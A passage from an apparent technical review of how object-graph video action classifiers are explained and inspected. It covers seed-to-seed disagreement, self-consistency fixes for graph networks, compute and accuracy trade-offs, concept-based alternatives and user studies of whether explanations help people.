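Architecture can greatly affect whether retrained models give the same explanation. *GRAFT* (2026) measures how many selected features two graph networks trained with different seeds share, as a fraction of all the features that either network selects. This fraction ranged from 0.11 for one combination of dataset and architecture to 1.00 for another. None of the graphs came from video.

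The driving researchers suggest two causes for the disagreement. One is symmetry in the data, where several cues are equally good reasons for the same action. A car might stop because a person is on the crossing or because a ball is rolling into the road, and a model can use either cue to predict the stop correctly. The other is excess capacity. A boosted-tree model stops growing when its performance levels off, but a neural network's size is fixed before training. A network that is too large has many redundant ways to compute the same answer.

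Symmetry and excess capacity could both be causes, and separating them would take further experiments. The researchers propose leaving out objects that the models had identified as relevant. If symmetry is the cause, networks should agree much more on scenes with only one possible reason to stop. If excess capacity is the cause, they should still disagree on those scenes, and smaller networks should agree more without losing accuracy.

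The paper's abstract goes further and suggests that the ambiguity is "an inherent property of the problem". The results seem to count partly against this, because the pair models agreed much more on the same scenes. But the comparison isn't clean, since the pair models also performed more similarly to one another and had slightly different features.

### When one network disagrees with itself

Even a single network can give two explanations of the same decision. The self-explaining networks described earlier predict the label from a selected part of the graph. If that part contains the evidence, running the network on it alone should select it again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that the second run often drops some edges and adds others, mostly ones that human annotators had labelled unimportant.

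Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. The network scores each edge using the vectors of its two nodes, which include messages from their neighbours. Weakening some edges changes those messages, so the scores of other edges change too.

They suggest that only some edges are sensitive to this, because the network has learned a firm high or low score for certain edges based on the nodes themselves, while the scores of the rest depend on whatever surrounds them. As evidence, they report that the scores of unimportant edges tended to change with those of their neighbours, while those of important edges stayed fairly stable. When they put a very strong penalty on the explanation's size, the important edges became sensitive as well, and accuracy fell from about 95% to 81%. They concede that this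 doesn't prove their account, because they can't observe the supposed categories of edge directly.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge that changed between the two runs:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores in the first and second runs, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose person–cup scores 0.80 in the first run and 0.78 in the second, while cup–towel scores 0.85 and 0.45. With η = 1, the corrected scores are 0.78 and 0.51, so person–cup moves into first place.

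The correction improved the ranking of annotated edges in all 16 combinations of four self-explaining networks and four datasets in the main experiment, by up to 3.9 points of AUC-ROC. It needs one extra run and added 4–6% to the computation. But AUC-ROC here measures agreement with human annotations, and tests of whether the explanation alone preserved the prediction gave mixed results. For one network on a set of molecules, the share of predictions that changed rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. Tai and colleagues attribute this rise to unfamiliar inputs, and note that this network's original explanations kept nearly 89% of the total possible edge weight, which makes the test easy to pass. They may be right, but the evidence that the corrected explanations are more plausible is much stronger than the evidence that they are more faithful.

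Another remedy is to fine-tune the network with a penalty on the difference between its two explanations. This often improves the scores more, but it requires further training and can also lower them. On the same molecules, the same network's AUC-ROC fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. With an added penalty on the explanation's size, the score was 98.3%.

Disagreement between seeds seems to have a related cause. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, attribute it to redundancy, meaning that training limits the explanation's size too weakly to exclude edges the label doesn't need. They recommend combining the explanations of several networks. Using five networks adds about 400% to the computation but catches some unreliable edges that a second run of one network misses. In the later experiments, using both methods worked better than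 only combining explanations.

All these tests used molecules and artificial graphs. The same idea could be used to check a video read-out with little computation, by keeping the ten top-ranked objects, running the graph stage again and comparing their new order with the original. In ViGAT, though, removing 40 objects rescales every row of the adjacency matrix, so the arithmetic alone should cause some reordering.

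### A procedure for several seeds

There seem to be no published comparisons of object rankings across retrained copies of a detector-and-graph video classifier. An inspector can make one as follows:

1. **Train about ten copies of the graph stage.** Change the starting weights, the order of the training clips and any dropout, and record each seed separately. Keep the detector fixed so that every copy ranks the same objects. This is affordable for a small graph stage such as Erdogan and colleagues' network.
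2. **Keep the accurate copies.** Set the tolerance beforehand, for example one point below the best, and report how many copies failed to reach it.
3. **Separate the clips by label.** If the copies give different action labels for a clip, record it as uncertain. Compare explanations only where all the copies agree on the label, so that the number of models stays the same for every clip.
4. **Rank the objects.** Use the same read-out for every copy. If the read-out involves random choices, repeat it on one copy to find out how much it varies by itself.
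5. **Compare the rankings with chance.** Report the average correlation, or W next to 1/m. For the top three objects, also report the average overlap. Two random top threes share 6% of their entries on average when there are 50 objects, but 75% when there are four.
6. **Report what the copies share.** Give the number of copies behind each object, for example "cup: in the top three for nine of ten copies". If no object reaches a threshold set in advance, report the explanation as uncertain.

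Apicella and colleagues recommend much the same for feature attributions, including the counts, because an average alone can hide strong disagreement. *Rashomon in the Streets* also proposes creating a consensus explanation and using the variation between models as a measure of uncertainty.

Agreement between copies doesn't make an explanation faithful. Ranking objects by detector confidence would give identical results for every copy, because it ignores the graph stage. *GRAFT* includes a similar baseline, which selects features by how often they occur and gets a perfect stability score. All the copies could also have learned the same shortcut. The objects that their explanations share therefore still need the removal tests.

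An object that only the deployed network ranks highly shouldn't go into a general account of how the design recognises the action. But it may cause that network's next mistake, so the inspector should keep it in the record for that network and test it there.

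## Deciding when the design is worth its cost

Checks like these take work, and classifiers that people can inspect are usually less accurate than the best end-to-end networks. In *Interpretable Action Recognition on Hard to Classify Actions*, Anichenko, Guerin and Gilbert (2024) give a small example of how inspection can help. They took a model with readable inputs, looked at the actions it confused most and tried to fix the cause.

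### One diagnosis and two repairs

Their model receives only the boxes around the hands and the two main objects, with no information about what anything looks like. It has a separate component for each action, which begins by dividing the clip into five phases:

1. The objects are in view and nothing has happened yet.
2. A hand enters, possibly carrying an object.
3. The hand does the critical part, such as putting the object down.
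4. The hand leaves.
5. The objects remain in view, with the result visible.

Each component learns to place these phases from about 25 labelled examples. It then describes every phase in numbers, such as an object's size, how far it has moved since the previous frame and whether it is moving with the hand. A random forest turns the numbers into a probability for that action. The system runs every component on the clip and outputs the action with the highest probability. Like the graph-network design, it separates finding objects from reasoning about how they relate, but it has no graph network.

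The three actions in the study were putting something into, onto and underneath something else. Anichenko and colleagues traced the confusion between them mainly to missing depth information. In a flat image, the boxes of a spoon and a mug can overlap in the same way whether the spoon is inside the mug or in front of it. Because the network had so few inputs, the researchers could work out what was missing, which would be much harder with a network that takes in a million pixel values.

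They tried two fixes. The first was a detector that labels each object as a container or not. It was only 69.0% accurate and seemed to learn particular kinds of object rather than what makes something hollow. The second was a network that estimates depth from a single image. It supplied the depths of the hand and both objects and the difference in depth between the objects.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Recall for "underneath" |
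|---|---|---|---|
| Box model before the repairs | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| With the container detector | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| With depth | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| With both | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Older end-to-end network | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| VideoMAE, a newer end-to-end network | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

(Precision is the share of a label's predictions that are right, and recall is the share of an action's clips that the model finds. The first two columns average over the three actions.)

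Depth raised precision and recall by 2 points each. The abstract calls this a significant improvement, but the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs. Each repair helped the model find more "underneath" clips but made it miss more "onto" clips, so part of the effect was to shift errors from one class to the other. The diagnosis may still be right, because the depth estimates were poor on clips with a lot of movement or unusual camera angles. An oracle-input test with true depths would show whether better estimates would help.

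Inspection gave the researchers a specific idea to test, but switching to VideoMAE would have improved accuracy far more. The box model was more accurate than the older end-to-end network, so choosing a readable model seems to mean giving up more accuracy now that end-to-end networks have improved.

Anichenko and colleagues also argue for readable models in audits. If a surveillance system flags someone from an ethnic minority and the police question them, people expect to be able to check the decision for racial bias. The box model has an advantage here because it never receives skin colour or clothing, so it can't use them. ViGAT's appearance vectors could contain both, and ranking the objects wouldn't rule that out. The box model's guarantee covers only the second stage, so a detector that misses some people's hands more often than others' would still pass that bias on.

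### Where the computing goes

ViGAT's graph stage uses very little of the computation. Gkalelis and colleagues counted 3.87 billion arithmetic operations for it to process one MiniKinetics video, compared with 34.4 trillion for the whole pipeline. Nearly all the other operations are used to detect and describe objects. With 30 frames and 50 objects per frame, the image network processes 1,500 cut-out objects as well as the 30 full frames. The total is in the same range as those of two large end-to-end video networks of the time, which needed 11.9 and 47.7 trillion operations.

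Training takes much less computation than these totals suggest, because the detector and the image network stay fixed. They run once per video, and the system stores the results. All the ViGAT experiments ran on PCs with a single graphics card.

The stored results also make many of the earlier checks practical. Deleting an object from the saved detections and rerunning the graph stage takes 3.87 billion operations, so an inspector could try nearly 8,900 such edits with the computation needed to process one video from scratch. Painting an object out of the video requires a full run each time.

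In ordinary use, every new clip needs the full 34.4 trillion operations. Running an end-to-end network on every clip and the object graph only on disputed ones would save money, but the read-out would then explain the graph network's answer instead of the end-to-end network's disputed one.

### Which actions suit it

The design fits actions in which objects change place or contact. In "put cup in sink", for example, the boxes and relations can show the cup leaving the hand and ending up inside the sink. This is why Materzynska and colleagues' box model did well on putting and taking but badly on tearing.

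The design is poorly suited to actions that differ mainly in body movement. In Diving-48, a dataset of about 17,000 clips, the dives differ only in how the diver moves, and the background stays largely the same. The detector would list much the same objects, a person and a pool, for every dive. *Spatio-Temporal Multi-Order Interaction for Video Recognition* (2026) cites earlier tests in which shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by up to about 33.6%, and using a single frame lowered it by up to about 70.2%.

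End-to-end networks handle such actions well. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports 90.1% on Diving-48 and 97.7% on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures. In *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026), even a network trained only on still images reached 85.3% on Diving-48 with a small trained network on top. This suggests much of the evidence is in the diver's posture, which a box labelled "person" leaves out.

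How a movement is performed is hard to put into words. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* reports a study in which people rated, from 1 to 5, how well a description matched the movement in a set of clips. Descriptions written by a language model averaged 2.3, descriptions by experts 3.4, and short animations of a stick figure 4.3. Relations such as "getting close" have the same weakness as the written descriptions, since they don't distinguish a gentle push from a shove.

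There is less direct evidence about speed. Tracked boxes record how fast a whole object moves, and Anichenko and colleagues' model uses this. But a system that turns the boxes into named relations discards most of this information. A box around a person also barely changes when they twist on the spot.

End-to-end networks now set the standard for accuracy, even for handled objects. The second version of Something-Something has 220,847 clips in 174 classes, according to *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026). Mur-Labadia (2026) reports 77.7% on this dataset in *V-JEPA 2.1*. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, from October 2026, gives 75.3% for a billion-parameter version of the same encoder and 75.9% for its own network of that size. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which describes a video-language model, lists a score of 84.5 for the dataset among question-answering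 tests, so that score may not be comparable with results for choosing from 174 labels.

These scores may somewhat overstate how well the encoders perform. *ALPS* (2026) points out that V-JEPA 2 had already trained on Something-Something videos before the test, so its score reflects performance on familiar material. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* also used the dataset in its initial training. The encoders' lead over an object-based system could be smaller on videos from a user's own factory or kitchen, but that would need testing.

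The closest recent object-based result is from Li and colleagues' network, which scored 66.8% on *Something-Else*. That test uses new combinations of verbs and objects, so the difference of about 11 points from V-JEPA 2.1 doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy the design loses.

### What the alternatives let a person see

DANCE, the system in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, explains an action in terms of movements, objects and scenes. It is a concept bottleneck model built on a video network, and its final linear layer computes the action from the concept scores alone. The movement concepts are typical sequences of body poses, which the system finds by grouping similar sequences in the training videos. A language model proposes the objects and scenes for each action.

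The read-out multiplies each concept's score by its weight for the predicted action. It is therefore specific to the label, which the in-degree isn't, and it matches the arithmetic of the last layer exactly. Accuracy stayed close to that of the same video network without the concepts:

| Model | KTH (%) | Penn Action (%) | HAA-100 (%) | UCF-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without concepts | 89.7 | 97.8 | 73.5 | 88.4 |
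| DANCE | 91.1 | 98.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 |

People can also edit the model. The model mislabelled one cricket clip as a table tennis shot because of the concept "table tennis club", and switching that concept off corrected the label. On videos with altered backgrounds, the final layer gave no weight to a movement typical of a volleyball spike. Raising that weight to 1 corrected 98 clips and caused one new error, without retraining.

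DANCE is a better choice than an object graph for sport and exercise, but its objects are harder to check. They have no boxes, so when a read-out lists the object "bench", an inspector can't see where in the frame the bench is supposed to be. The concept scores also come from a description of the whole video, which makes leakage possible.

Participants in the user study chose which of two explanations better helped them understand why the model had predicted an action. Over 70% of responses favoured DANCE over each of the three other methods. The paper presents this as evidence that its explanations are more faithful as well as easier to interpret. But the participants had no way of knowing what the model had used to make its prediction, so the study supports only the claim that the explanations are easier to interpret.

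Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Language Model Guided Interpretable Video Action Reasoning*, stay closer to the object graph. Their 2024 system, LaIAR, detects people and objects and builds a vector for each person–object pair in each frame. A selector keeps some of these vectors and sets the rest to zero, and a transformer names the action from what remains. During training, a second network does the same with relations written as words, and the video network learns to match its choices. (This second network is the "language model" of the title, and is much more limited than a chatbot.)

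For a clip of someone putting down a box, the read-out is "holding box" followed by "not holding box", which is easier to check against the video than a ranking of objects. But each phrase is the nearest label to a vector that may contain much more information than the label conveys. The system adds a summary of all the relations to every vector before the selection, so a relation missing from the read-out can still affect the action label.

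The read-outs can also be long. A version trained without the second network's guidance kept an average of 26 of about 37 relations per video on Charades and 14 of about 50 on the simpler CAD-120.

LaIAR's mean average precision on Charades was 45.1%, compared with 42.5% for an earlier whole-frame system. With annotated boxes instead of detected ones, it was 63.6%, so the detector remains a serious limit. On CAD-120, LaIAR's average recall was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for Zhuo and colleagues' hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues show an example of an explanation but don't test whether it helps people.

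Many people would now ask a video-language model what happens in a clip and why. It can answer in ordinary sentences about any action, but its explanation is also model output and needn't describe how it reached the label. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) give a reason for caution in *Learning to Deny*. They collected clips that show the usual people, objects and setting of an action without the action itself, such as someone sitting at a piano but not playing. Models had to choose from 11 options, including "none".

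Most of the models recognised over 90% of the actions that took place. When the action was absent, people were right 86.6% of the time, the best model 51.5%, and most models between 20% and 35%. Four of the five models that write out their reasoning scored only 10.3% to 20.9% and often described actions that weren't in the video. Most of the models tested were small open ones from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

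Abdullah and colleagues then added a prompt describing a graph of persons, objects, location, spatial relations, interactions and motion, and how these lead to an action. In a test where "none" was always the right answer, one model's score rose from 16.0% to 37.4% on Something-Something and from 48.2% to 70.9% on Diving-48. Part of the gain may come from the model answering "none" more readily, since always answering "none" would score 100%.

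Such a prompt isn't a substitute for a graph stage because it describes kinds of node in general, not the objects in the clip, which leaves an inspector nothing to check. Shuffling the graph's edges also made little difference to models without extra training. It usually lowered accuracy in models trained on questions about the graph, which suggests that they had begun to use its structure.

Leaving out the object and interaction nodes did little harm for 25 actions that involve only the body and the location, such as cliff diving. This is consistent with objects adding little for such actions, but models that are unaffected by shuffled edges may also be unaffected by missing nodes.

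### Whether explanations help people judge a model

No study seems to have tested whether people are better at judging a detector-and-graph video classifier when they have its object-and-relation explanations. The closest is *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020). Its system also has two stages. A neural network labels the actions, objects and locations in each frame of a kitchen video, and a probabilistic model then relates the labels over time. The system answers questions such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?"

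The researchers recruited 160 people online and divided them into four groups. The first group saw only the video, and the second also saw the system's answers. The third saw the answers with the system's real explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the most likely combinations of action, object and location. The fourth saw the same answers with explanations taken from other questions. Everyone answered 20 questions, and the system was right on 16 of them.

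People with real explanations made fewer errors than any other group. The system's answers alone did not significantly improve results over the video alone. Mismatched explanations were worse than none because people began to reject correct answers.

Each group that had used the system then predicted its answers to 20 new questions. The explanations had helped people do the task better, but they made no significant difference to these predictions. Much of the benefit may have come from the marked segments, which took people straight to the right part of the video, so an object graph without them might help less.

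The study also leaves out the most worrying case, an unfaithful explanation that looks plausible. People rated the mismatched explanations as less useful, so many probably noticed that something was wrong. They would have no such clue if an unfaithful ranking put "person" and "cup" at the top for "put cup in sink". *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that people tend to take an explanation as a sign of competence, and that simply being given one can increase their trust.

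A study of object graphs could reuse the prediction task and add a group given plausible but unfaithful read-outs, such as objects ranked by detector confidence. If that group trusted the model as much as the group given tested read-outs, the explanations would be persuading people without helping them understand the model.

### Choosing by purpose

Kundu and colleagues distinguish explanations of one prediction from explanations of a model's overall behaviour, and note that developers don't need the same details as carers or clinicians. The same object graph can therefore be worth using for one purpose and not for another.

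| Purpose | When the design is worth using | What to have ready | When to choose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The errors involve handled objects, and the team can change the detector or the graph stage | Saved detections, and annotated boxes for a sample of clips | Accuracy is all that matters, or the actions differ in body movement |
| Auditing one decision | The dispute is about what the detector found, or the graph stage receives only readable inputs | A way to switch off any bypass branch, and removal tests on the disputed clip | The auditor needs the full reason for the label, but the nodes carry appearance vectors |
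| Auditing a whole model | The auditor is looking for shortcuts that involve particular objects | Removal and swap tests on clips chosen in advance, repeated after each retraining | The auditor only needs to know how the model behaves, which clips with the action missing can test in any model |
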